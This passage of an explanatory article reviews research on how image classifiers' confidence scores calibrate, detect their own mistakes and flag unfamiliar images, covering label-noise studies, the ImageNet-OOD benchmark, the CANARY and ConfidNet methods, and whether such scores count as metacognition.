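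This also explains how temperature scaling can make calibration worse. If it raises that network's confidence by 8 points, the confidence will match the accuracy on ordinary pictures but be 7 points too high on the blurred ones. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth.

The results were similar on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that do show ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, who also made ImageNet-O, selected them because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The older networks became extremely overconfident, while the calibration of the newer ones hardly changed. When Hekler and colleagues adjusted ConvNeXt's confidence with a correction learned on ordinary pictures, its calibration on ImageNet-A got worse.

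The newer networks' advantage did not carry over to medical images. After further training on pictures of skin lesions, all the networks Hekler and colleagues tested became less well calibrated as damage to the pictures increased. The researchers suspect that the stability on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar pictures rather than from the networks' design. Large training sets are not always enough, however. CLIP, a vision-language model, is miscalibrated when it classifies pictures without further training for the task, according to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023). So a user can only tell whether a recent network's confidence is too high, too low or about right by checking it on labelled pictures like those it will classify.

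### A comparison under common conditions

Researchers have proposed many other scores for ranking a classifier's answers. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that separate groups were testing these scores on different problems with different measures, so they compared the scores under common conditions. Using six datasets, they tested each score on ordinary test pictures and on several kinds of changed ones, including damaged pictures, new varieties of a known class (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape), and entirely new classes.

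They used AURC because some methods change how the classifier is trained, and therefore which mistakes it makes. In the example with six answers, suppose a change in training makes the right answer at 0.55 wrong. The classifier now makes three mistakes instead of two, yet the AUROC improves from 0.50 to 0.78 because the new mistake is easy to detect. The AURC correctly gets worse, rising from 0.30 to 0.33.

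The table gives some of the results for convolutional networks, with AURC written as an average error rate. Dropout averaging runs the network 50 times on each picture, with different random parts disabled each time, and averages the probabilities. The last three methods, ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and one by DeVries and Taylor, train the network to produce a separate confidence score. iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals, and CAMELYON contains microscope images of tissue.

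| Score | iWildCam | CAMELYON | CAMELYON, changed pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 6.2% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 0.56% | 9.3% |
| Dropout averaging | 5.3% | 0.7% | 15.1% | 0.52% | 8.1% |
| ConfidNet | 14.3% | 0.5% | 13.2% | 0.53% | 8.9% |
| DeepGamblers | 10.1% | 0.4% | 21.8% | 0.54% | 8.9% |
| DeVries and Taylor | 9.6% | 3.4% | 28.2% | 0.52% | 9.8% |

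Each of the trained scores beat plain confidence under some conditions and did much worse under others. None of the methods from the literature was better under all conditions. Dropout averaging was often slightly better, but with a vision transformer on the changed CAMELYON pictures, it raised the average error rate from 6% to 30%. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar images tended to do better only when the pictures showed new classes.

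Jaeger and colleagues also found that other researchers had probably underestimated how well plain confidence detects errors, because of rounding. If the highest score leads the others by 20 in one picture and by 30 in another, the confidences first differ at the ninth decimal place. Computers commonly store such numbers with 32 bits, which rounds both to exactly 1, so the two answers tie. On CIFAR-10, storing the numbers with 64 bits raised the AUROC of a vision transformer's confidence from 0.859 to 0.949. Dividing the scores by a temperature before the softmax also reduces the problem by keeping the values away from 1.

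Similar results have since appeared for video. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared scores for networks that recognise actions such as those in sports or cooking. On three of their four datasets, plain confidence was clearly better at finding mistakes than two scores designed for unfamiliar inputs, and on the fourth it was almost as good. Their own training method, designed for finding mistakes, improved on plain confidence. They also note that outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about unrelated pictures, does not help find ordinary mistakes. It also reduces the spread of confidence on familiar pictures, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

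### Adding a distance to confidence

A recent method combines confidence with one more measurement. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) looked for signs of error in the features, the numbers that the network's last layer uses to calculate the class scores. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has 768 features for each picture. Confidence reduces these to a single number, so very different pictures can get the same confidence.

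For example, suppose a classifier uses only two features, u and v, and the score for "dog" exceeds the score for "cat" by 2u + v. For pictures with features (1, 1) and (−2, 7), the difference is 3 and the confidence is 0.953. If all the correctly classified dogs in the training set have features close to (1, 1), the second picture is very unusual for a dog, but it gets the same confidence as the first.

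At each point in ViT-B/16's feature space, only one direction of small change in the features affects the confidence. Small changes in the 767 directions at right angles to it have practically no effect. This alone doesn't show that those directions contain anything useful about errors, so Shin and Kim tested which measurements still helped when combined with confidence. Their resulting method, CANARY, leaves the network unchanged.

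1. It takes the training pictures that the network classifies correctly and finds the 512 principal components along which their features vary most. It removes these components from every picture's features, which leaves 256 numbers for ViT-B/16.
2. For a new picture, it compares these remaining numbers with those of the correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class, and measures the distance to the hundredth nearest.
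3. It converts the confidence and the distance into ranks between 0 and 1 by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation pictures. A low confidence or a long distance gives a rank close to 0.
4. It combines the two ranks into one score:

score = w · log(confidence rank) + (1 − w) · log(distance rank)

Shin and Kim used ordinary validation pictures to choose the weight w for each network. The weight was between 0.70 and 0.95, so confidence always counted for more than distance.

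Suppose two answers both have a confidence rank of 0.5, but their distance ranks are 0.5 and 0.01. With a weight of 0.8, their scores are −0.69 and −1.48. The second answer then scores the same as one with an average distance and a confidence rank of 0.19. With a weight of 0.95, that equivalent confidence rank is 0.41. The method can therefore move a suspicious answer down the list, but seldom far at the higher weight.

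The first step removes the directions that mostly separate the classes, because confidence already reflects how clearly a picture belongs to one class. One of Shin and Kim's tests shows how much distance and confidence overlap. Comparing a picture with its predicted class instead of with all training pictures raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with confidence. On difficult natural photographs, however, the comparison with the predicted class still made a difference.

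### How much the distance adds

Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each, for a total of 385 tests. CANARY's excess AURC was at least as good as that of plain confidence in 382 of them. Its AUROC was at least as good in 379, and in the other six it was worse by at most 0.0002. None of the 19 other methods they tried was nearly as reliable.

The count does not measure the size of the gains, and the conditions overlap heavily because, for each network, 75 of the 77 are damaged versions of the same ImageNet validation pictures. The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Shin and Kim also tested the method on ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs that is not part of the 385. The table shows the AUROC for plain confidence, then for CANARY.

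| Network | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.6842 → 0.6865 | 0.8272 → 0.8289 | 0.8217 → 0.8217 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5538 → 0.5562 | 0.8244 → 0.8306 | 0.8104 → 0.8121 |
| Swin-B | 0.6685 → 0.6798 | 0.8197 → 0.8388 | 0.7941 → 0.8086 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.6982 → 0.7117 | 0.8373 → 0.8519 | 0.8181 → 0.8258 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.6240 → 0.6396 | 0.8133 → 0.8413 | 0.8023 → 0.8197 |

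The largest gain in the table is 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R. For ViT-B/16, the average gain over all 77 conditions was 0.0008, which means that about eight more of every 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer were in the right order.

Both scores did badly on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in only 55% of pairs, little better than chance, and adding the distance barely helped. This is roughly what one would expect, since the photographs were chosen because they fooled a network of the same design.

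Shin and Kim found larger gains for networks whose confidence ranked ordinary validation pictures less well. The network's design does not seem to be the reason, because the pattern also held for two copies of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of training. The copy with the better confidence ranking gained 0.08 points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.42. Developers can therefore use this ranking to estimate in advance whether the method is worth adding, although the evidence comes from only nine ImageNet networks.

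On ImageNet-R, an older method called fDBD, which uses the distance to the boundaries between classes, had a higher AUROC than CANARY for all five networks. For ViT-B/16, it reached 0.856, compared with 0.829 for CANARY. But fDBD was worse than plain confidence in most of the 385 conditions, by as much as 0.066, so a user who doesn't know what kind of pictures to expect would have no good reason to prefer it.

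### Confident mistakes that remain

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, plain confidence ranked these five networks' answers with an AUROC between 0.848 and 0.878. Confidence therefore contains information about errors, but when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher confidence 12% to 15% of the time. Some of those answers may not have been wrong, since reviewers dismissed 44% of another network's apparent mistakes on ImageNet. When a label is wrong, a confident correct answer counts as an error and lowers the AUROC.

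Other confident mistakes are real, and CANARY can't detect all of them. Shin and Kim point out that it fails when a picture looks typical of the wrong class. If a dog of one large white breed looks just like a typical dog of another, the network may give the wrong breed with high confidence, and the picture's features will also be close to those of the training pictures of that breed. They suggest that finding such mistakes will take information beyond these features.

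## Do detectors of unfamiliar images still work after training on wrong labels?

Many detectors of unfamiliar images are formulas that developers add to a finished classifier without retraining it. Researchers usually test them on classifiers trained with carefully checked labels. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained hundreds of classifiers on labels with known errors. The detectors got worse even when only 9% of the labels were wrong, and most were poor at telling an unfamiliar image from a familiar one that the classifier misclassifies.

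### What the detectors measure

The simplest detector measures confidence using the class probabilities. Others use the class scores that go into the softmax, or the features from which the network calculates those scores.

Energy combines all the scores into one number. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the formula as

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / T)

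where sᵢ is the score of class i and T is a temperature. A picture with high energy counts as unfamiliar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) argues that ordinary training already lowers the energy of familiar pictures. With T = 1, it is the negative of the value that Peng and colleagues used to sort unlabelled pictures, and it rises when all the scores fall together, which the softmax probabilities don't show.

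The Mahalanobis detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures how far a picture's features f(x) are from the average features μ_c of the closest class:

D(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the features usually vary around the class averages. Its inverse makes a deviation count for less in directions where the features vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A picture that differs from the average dog by 2 in the more variable feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in the other feature, the distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

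*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the individual training pictures instead of class averages. It scales every picture's features to a length of one and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training picture:

z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

D(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

If the three nearest training pictures are at distances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, D is 0.1 for k = 1 but 0.7 for k = 3. A larger k keeps a single stray training picture from making an unfamiliar picture look familiar. This detector needs no labels, whereas the Mahalanobis detector needs them to calculate the class averages.

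GRAM, another feature-based detector, also uses the network's earlier layers. It multiplies pairs of features within a layer and compares the products with their range for the training images of each class.

### 396 classifiers and 20 detectors

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used three kinds of network: the convolutional ResNet-18, a compact transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which consists of multilayer perceptrons. They trained each on 22 sets of labels. Six of these contained real errors:

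- three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, with 9%, 17% and 40% wrong;
- human labels for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, with 40% wrong, and for its twenty broader groups, with 26% wrong;
- website labels for about 25,000 Clothing1M pictures, with 38% wrong.

For each of the six sets of real noisy labels, the researchers made two artificial sets with the same noise rate. One had uniform errors, and the other matched the real labels' rates of confusion between classes. The remaining four sets were the clean labels for the same pictures.

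They trained each network from three random starting points and saved two versions, one with the best validation accuracy and one from the end of training. This made 3 × 22 × 3 × 2 = 396 classifiers. They tested 20 detectors on each classifier with seven sets of unfamiliar pictures: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, satellite images, food, products from online shops, and a few ImageNet classes. Their AUROC figures are medians over these seven sets, and the test labels were always clean.

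When 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all networks and detectors fell by more than 5 points. The table shows how well five of the detectors performed with real label errors. Each value comes from the best of the 18 classifiers trained on that set of labels.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | 38% wrong |
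|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.825 | 0.799 | 0.709 | 0.776 | 0.660 |
| Energy | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.830 | 0.814 | 0.737 | 0.852 | 0.763 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.833 | 0.757 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.867 | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.871 | 0.910 |
| GRAM | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.886 | 0.829 | 0.763 | 0.910 | 0.891 |

On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, plain confidence lost almost 9 points and GRAM almost 6. On Clothing1M, the Mahalanobis detector did better after training on the wrong labels than on the clean ones. Luck may be part of the reason, since each figure comes from the best of 18 classifiers. That selection also makes all the figures optimistic.

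### Why mistakes lower the AUROC

A classifier trained on wrong labels makes more mistakes on familiar pictures. The usual AUROC still counts those pictures as familiar, so a detector does well only if it scores them as more familiar than the unfamiliar ones. If the classifier's accuracy on familiar pictures is a, the AUROC is a weighted sum:

AUROC(familiar, unfamiliar) = a · AUROC(right, unfamiliar) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong, unfamiliar)

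Here "right" and "wrong" refer to familiar pictures that the classifier gets right or wrong. Suppose detectors A and B both separate correctly classified pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.95. When separating misclassified pictures from unfamiliar ones, A has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and B has 0.8.

| Classifier's accuracy | Overall AUROC of A | Overall AUROC of B |
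|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.89 |

When the classifier is accurate, the two detectors look almost the same, because it misclassifies only 5% of the familiar pictures. Researchers who test on clean CIFAR-10 could easily overlook A's weakness. At 60% accuracy, the difference grows to 12 points.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured the two parts separately and found that many real detectors resemble A. Plain confidence had a median AUROC of about 0.5 across all the classifiers for telling misclassified pictures from unfamiliar ones. Only four of the 20 detectors, including GRAM and Mahalanobis, had a median of 0.6 or more, and the other 16 had medians of 0.55 or less.

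This is not surprising for detectors that use only the classifier's confidence. A classifier can divide its probability between "cat" and "dog" in exactly the same way for a blurred dog as for a fox, which is neither.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found at most a weak correlation between a classifier's accuracy and how well a detector separated the classifier's mistakes from unfamiliar pictures. Making a classifier more accurate therefore leaves its remaining mistakes about as hard to separate as before, although it raises the overall AUROC because the classifier misclassifies fewer familiar pictures. Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers are usually better at detecting unfamiliar pictures, and some researchers concluded that improving the classifier would improve detection.

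### What helped and what did not

The detectors that worked best after training on wrong labels mostly measured distances between features. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that these distances depend more on how a picture looks and less on which class the network predicts. The network may classify a blurred picture of a dog as a cat, but the picture's features can still be close to those of many training pictures. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the closest class average, even if the network predicts a different class.

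The Mahalanobis detector did better with class averages from the noisy training set than with averages from 1,000 validation pictures with clean labels. On CIFAR-10, the training set has about 5,000 pictures per class, compared with about 100 in the validation set, and the larger number apparently made up for the wrong labels. GRAM did slightly better with the clean labels.

However, GRAM's good results depend on the kind of network. It worked best on ResNet-18, but on MLP-Mixer and the transformer its AUROC was often below 0.5, which means it tended to rate unfamiliar pictures as more familiar than the real test pictures. A version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers had the same problem. The researchers don't know the cause, so developers who use another kind of network can't rely on the best figures in the table.

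The kind of label error also affected detection. At the same noise rate, classifiers reached similar accuracy with uniform, class-dependent and real errors, but most detectors did worst after training on uniform errors. Uniform errors affect all pictures equally, so the network learns to assign lower confidence to everything, and its scores for familiar pictures fall towards those for unfamiliar ones. If the errors are mostly between shirts and sweaters, it can still assign high confidence to shoes. In the search for wrong labels, by contrast, uniform errors were the easiest to find.

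Early stopping helped almost all the detectors. Temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence, detected unfamiliar images less well than unscaled confidence did when the researchers chose the temperature to fit the validation labels. Those labels come from familiar images, so a temperature that fits them well may not work for unfamiliar ones.

Developers rarely train a network from scratch, and the seven unfamiliar sets look very different from most of the training pictures. The researchers therefore also tested ResNet-50 networks that were pretrained on ImageNet. They trained these further on half the classes in a collection of bird species or aircraft models, and used the other half as the unfamiliar classes. They added 10% or 20% uniform label noise and sorted the unfamiliar classes into three levels of difficulty. More noise and harder classes each moved the AUROC closer to 0.5,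 and all 20 detectors were still poor at separating misclassified pictures from unfamiliar ones.

In these experiments, the researchers tested only detectors added after ordinary training. They did not test whether finding and removing the wrong labels first, or training on unrelated pictures, would restore detection.

### What newer detectors respond to

The classifier's mistakes also affect comparisons between detectors when it is trained on the standard labels. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) distinguishes two goals. In new-class detection, a detector should flag pictures of classes that are not on the list and accept everything else, including pictures that the classifier gets wrong. In failure detection, it should flag every wrong answer, which includes any answer to a picture from a new class.

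An example with three pictures shows how far these goals can diverge. The pictures are a dog that the classifier gets right, a dog that it gets wrong, and a teapot, which is not on the list. The table gives the AUROC for two possible rankings of the pictures, from most to least familiar.

| Ranking | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|
| Right dog, teapot, wrong dog | 0.5 | 1 |
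| Wrong dog, right dog, teapot | 1 | 0.5 |

The lower ranking is perfect for finding new classes, yet it puts the classifier's mistake at the top.

To compare detectors fairly, Yang and colleagues built a new test set of unfamiliar images for networks trained on ImageNet. Images in older sets often came from different sources than the training images, so a detector could succeed by detecting a difference in style. Some sets also contained familiar objects. ImageNet-O includes pastry dough, although "dough" is an ImageNet class. The researchers took pictures from ImageNet-21K, which has the same origin as the training set, and removed broader and narrower versions of the 1,000 training classes. They also removed all living things, because their categories overlap in inconsistent ways. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand to avoid lookalikes such as violins and violas, which left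 637 classes.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors. OpenImage-O is an older set of unfamiliar images from a different source. The failure-detection column uses ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | New classes in OpenImage-O | New classes in ImageNet-OOD | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
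| Highest score | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.550 |

ViM, which combines energy with a measure of unusual features, beat plain confidence by more than 4 points on the older set but had no advantage on the new one. Using the highest class score without softmax improved new-class detection by 0.7 points but made failure detection 2.8 points worse. Yang and colleagues traced this to misclassified ImageNet pictures, which the highest score ranked as more familiar than plain confidence did. The two methods ranked the unfamiliar pictures almost identically, so the gain in new-class detection came from counting more of the classifier's mistakes as familiar.

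The newer detectors also reacted strongly to changes in appearance. A ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich in one ImageNet photograph with almost 100% confidence. After the researchers zoomed in, the model's confidence was 98%, still higher than for 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. ViM rated the original photograph as more familiar than over 99% of those pictures, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them. When the familiar pictures were drawings and other renditions from ImageNet-R, ViM's AUROC for new classes was 0.359, which means it usually rated a rendition of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. Plain confidence did better, at 0.480, but was still no better than guessing.

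Some of this sensitivity exists before a network is trained. The researchers applied seven detectors to untrained networks with random weights. No picture is familiar to such a network, so the detectors should have performed at chance. They did on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to rate blurred pictures as unfamiliar and pictures with added noise as familiar.

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors did well in the label-noise experiments but were worst or nearly worst here. The test images probably explain much of this difference, because digits and satellite images look very different from CIFAR-10, while ImageNet-OOD closely resembles ImageNet. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the Mahalanobis distance as effective for images far from the training data and unsatisfactory for those nearby. Its method adds a nearest-neighbour score to that distance.

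A detector's performance also depends on how it handles features. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report that a version of the Mahalanobis detector with rescaled features scored best in 34% of their ImageNet comparisons, while the original scored best in 6%. So the advantage of feature distances after training on wrong labels may not extend to unfamiliar images that resemble the training set.

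### Evaluating both kinds of error

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers. Scores based on the class probabilities were best at finding mistakes on familiar pictures on both types of network. For unfamiliar pictures, the best score depended on the network and on how different the pictures were from familiar ones. On convolutional networks, energy and the highest class score did well when the unfamiliar pictures resembled familiar ones, and feature-based scores became more competitive when the pictures were very different.

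The researchers kept the two tasks apart by comparing unfamiliar pictures only with correctly classified ones. This measures the "right" part of the weighted sum and leaves out the "wrong" part. It is a fair test of how well a score separates correctly classified pictures from unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show whether the score can do the same for misclassified pictures.

They also tried to use measurements of a network, such as how tightly its training features cluster by class, to predict which detectors would suit it. Predictions learned on one convolutional design worked well on another. But on ImageNet networks and vision transformers, the predicted shortlists of detectors did about as well as random shortlists of the same size.

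Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, put both kinds of error into one test and used two scores with separate thresholds. The system accepts an answer only if one score rates the picture as familiar enough and the other, plain confidence, rates the answer as reliable enough. The researchers measure the result with an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

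Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of familiar pictures for which the system gives a right answer and accepts it. Suppose there are 100 familiar pictures, and a system with one threshold accepts 70 right answers and 5 wrong ones on those pictures, plus answers on 25 unfamiliar pictures. Precision and recall are both 0.70, and so is F1. If a second threshold removes 15 of the unfamiliar pictures and 2 of the right answers, precision rises to 0.82, recall falls to 0.68 and F1 rises to 0.74.

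For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding GRAM as a second score alongside plain confidence raised F1 from 57.0% to 59.2% on unfamiliar pictures that look very different from the training set. On unfamiliar pictures that look similar to the training set, the best second score raised F1 only from 67.4% to 67.7%. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the test pictures themselves. Adding a second score can't lower that F1, because its threshold can always be set low enough to accept every picture.

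They also ran a stricter test. They chose the thresholds on a set of pictures whose unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, then applied them to a set whose unfamiliar images were MNIST digits. Plain confidence had an F1 of 24.4%, a detector called ReAct 24.9%, and the two together 26.0%. The best possible thresholds would have given 31.9%. So adding a second score helped a little, but the thresholds did not transfer well to a new kind of unfamiliar picture.

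Changing the training helped more on similar pictures. SURE+, the researchers' own method, combines altered training pictures with techniques that make training more stable. It raised F1 to 70.7% on similar unfamiliar pictures and 61.4% on very different ones, using plain confidence alone. It also raised the classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, so some of the gain comes from having fewer mistakes to detect.

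### Whether a detector should flag both

A user who only wants right answers has good reason to reject both misclassified and unfamiliar pictures. Plain confidence can't tell the two apart, but that doesn't matter to this user as long as it is lower for both than for right answers. The usual AUROC for unfamiliar pictures is then misleading, because it penalises a detector for flagging a misclassified familiar picture. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues question whether detectors should ignore mistakes on familiar pictures. The same user would also want to accept a drawing of a dog that the classifier labels correctly, however unusual it looks.

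Developers who want to find new classes need to separate pictures of new objects from misclassified pictures of familiar ones, and wrong training labels make this harder. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted pictures show new objects, and a detector flags these along with every picture the classifier gets wrong among the other 950. If the classifier is 95% accurate on familiar pictures, it makes about 48 mistakes, so roughly half of the flagged pictures show new objects. If wrong labels have reduced its accuracy to 60%, it makes 380 mistakes, and developers have to look through 430 flagged pictures to find the 50 new objects. They also need to know which kind of picture they have found because a new object needs a new class, while a mistake on a familiar one may call for corrected training labels.

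## Do these systems monitor themselves at all?

In the experiments so far, researchers calculated a score from a network and used it to look for the network's mistakes. This doesn't show whether the network monitors itself. Psychologists study self-monitoring in people and animals, and call it metacognition, which means thinking about one's own thinking, such as realising that one doesn't know an answer. Their tests rely on behaviour, so researchers can apply them to machines too.

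### How psychologists test for metacognition

The most direct test is to have people rate their confidence after each answer and compare the ratings with their accuracy. Calibration and AUROC can be computed for these ratings as they are for a classifier's confidence.

Animals and infants can't give ratings, but they can opt out of hard trials. Suppose a monkey gets 70% of trials right when it has to answer every one. When it can decline, it skips a quarter of the trials and gets 80% of the rest right. Skipping at random would have left its accuracy at about 70%, so its choices must be related to its chance of being right. But the monkey could do this without assessing itself at all, if it had learned that faint pictures seldom earn a reward and skipped those.

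Another test is whether someone reacts to an error before receiving any feedback. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) describes experiments in which infants aged one and a half pointed to one of two boxes to get a hidden toy. The infants persisted longer when they had chosen the right box. When they could ask a parent for help, they did so mainly on trials where they were likely to be wrong. After a wrong choice, one-year-olds showed the same electrical brain signal that adults show just after an error.

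Researchers have also found metacognition in nonhuman animals by measuring whether they stick to a choice or opt out. In other experiments, inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex impaired judgements about performance without impairing performance itself. This suggests that the brain handles the two at least partly separately.

People are often wrong about their own accuracy. According to Dehaene and colleagues, they tend to be overconfident about what they perceive, and they can recall false memories without doubting them. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the primary visual cortex, make the opposite mistake. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can locate objects there while believing they are guessing. So poor calibration alone doesn't show that a classifier has no self-monitoring.

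### Self-monitoring as a separate kind of processing

Dehaene and colleagues divide what people call consciousness into two kinds of processing. One is global availability, in which the whole system can use a piece of information for planning, memory and speech. The other is self-monitoring, in which the system gets information about its own processing. They count all other processing as unconscious, including much of face recognition.

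Their example is a car's low-fuel light. When it comes on, the car's other systems don't respond, and the car drives past gas stations even if they are on its GPS map. With global availability, the navigation system could use the fuel warning to plan a stop. With self-monitoring, the car would also keep a list of its own abilities, estimate how likely each was to succeed, and update the estimates when a part failed.

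Self-monitoring and global availability can each occur without the other. Typists slow down after a mistake even when they don't consciously notice it, which is self-monitoring without global availability. A confidently recalled false memory is globally available but poorly monitored. In one experiment, bright dots shown to one eye kept people from seeing faint moving dots shown to the other. The unseen dots still helped people judge the direction of a later display, but did not affect their confidence in that judgement.

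The review concludes that most machine-learning systems do not monitor themselves, because they don't represent the limits of what they have learned. It makes exceptions for programs that calculate with probability distributions and for systems in which a second network predicts the performance of the first.

Carter, Hohwy and colleagues (2018), in *Conscious machines: Defining questions*, replied that the review had asked the wrong questions. They argued that to find out whether machines are conscious, we have to ask whether they have subjective experiences, such as seeing colours or feeling emotions. They held that neither kind of processing is necessary or sufficient for experience. They also pointed out that many AI systems already produce confidence estimates. If such abilities were strong evidence of consciousness, some existing machines would have to count as conscious.

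Dehaene and his co-authors replied that the first objection assumes what it needs to prove, because experience may be nothing more than these kinds of processing. They cited blindsight, which impairs both experience and aspects of the two kinds of processing. In a separate letter, Spatola and Urbanska argued that people should start thinking now about the legal status of robots.

A classifier might monitor its answers without experiencing anything, so we don't have to settle the dispute over experience first. The main question for classifiers is whether a confidence estimate counts as self-monitoring.

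### The case for and against plain confidence

A classifier's confidence passes the first two tests to some extent. On CIFAR-10, the right answer had higher confidence in 93% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and withholding the least confident answers usually lowers the error rate among the rest. Psychologists would take the same pattern in a person's confidence ratings as evidence of metacognition.

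However, the classifier computes its confidence from the same scores as its answer, so it has no second assessment that could contradict the first. This is also why an ordinary classifier fails the third test. Its weights are fixed, so running it again on the same picture gives the same scores and answer.

Dehaene and colleagues give two possible explanations of how people catch their own errors, neither of which applies to a standard classifier. The brain may continue to collect evidence after responding, or two circuits may process the same input separately and signal an error when their results differ.

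Ordinary training also gives the network no target for whether its answer is right. It does reward less confident predictions when similar pictures have conflicting labels. But this uncertainty is about which label the annotators chose, and it fades as the network memorises individual pictures.

The network also has no independent evidence about its labels. A person who learns from a badly labelled picture book can look at real dogs, ask someone, or hear a supposed cat bark. The network has only the other pictures and their labels. These can expose some isolated errors early in training, but not an error that most similar pictures share.

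### A second network that predicts the errors

ConfidNet is one possible exception. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) starts from the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Suppose the classifier gives a picture 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The classifier's confidence is 0.6 whether or not the picture shows a cat. The true-class probability is 0.6 if the picture shows a cat, but only 0.3 if it shows a dog.

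If the true-class probability is above one half, the answer must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong, because at least one other class must have a probability above 1/K. With ten classes, the answer could be either right or wrong only when the value is between 0.1 and 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the researchers found that right and wrong answers hardly overlapped when ranked by true-class probability.

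Nobody knows the true class of a new picture, so ConfidNet estimates the probability that the classifier gives to that class. This small five-layer network takes the classifier's internal features as input. The developers keep the classifier fixed and train ConfidNet to match the probability that the classifier gives to each training picture's label. They then also adjust the layers that produce the features, but they do this in a separate copy so that the classifier's answers don't change.

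| Classifier | AUROC, plain confidence | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR for errors, plain confidence | AUPR for errors, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, multilayer perceptron | 0.971 | 0.978 | 37.7% | 57.4% |
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.934 | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 72.0% | 73.7% |

ConfidNet beat plain confidence in every case, but on photographs the gains were small compared with the near-perfect separation that the real true-class probability allows. Jaeger and colleagues later found it far worse than plain confidence on photographs of wild animals. A larger monitor doesn't seem to help, because *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that making ConfidNet deeper left its performance unchanged.

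ConfidNet had few errors to learn from because a classifier makes few mistakes on its own training pictures. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of them, compared with 66.0% of held-out pictures. Training ConfidNet on held-out pictures instead barely improved it on CIFAR-100 and made it worse on the other datasets, perhaps because the held-out sets were small.

Corbière and colleagues did not test ConfidNet with wrong labels, but its training target makes some effects predictable. Suppose 20 of 100 similar pictures of dogs are labelled "cat", and the classifier gives all 100 a probability of 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat. ConfidNet's target is then 0.8 for the 80 pictures labelled "dog" and 0.2 for the 20 labelled "cat". If ConfidNet can't tell the two groups apart, its best estimate for every picture is the average, 0.68, even though "dog" is the right answer for all 100.

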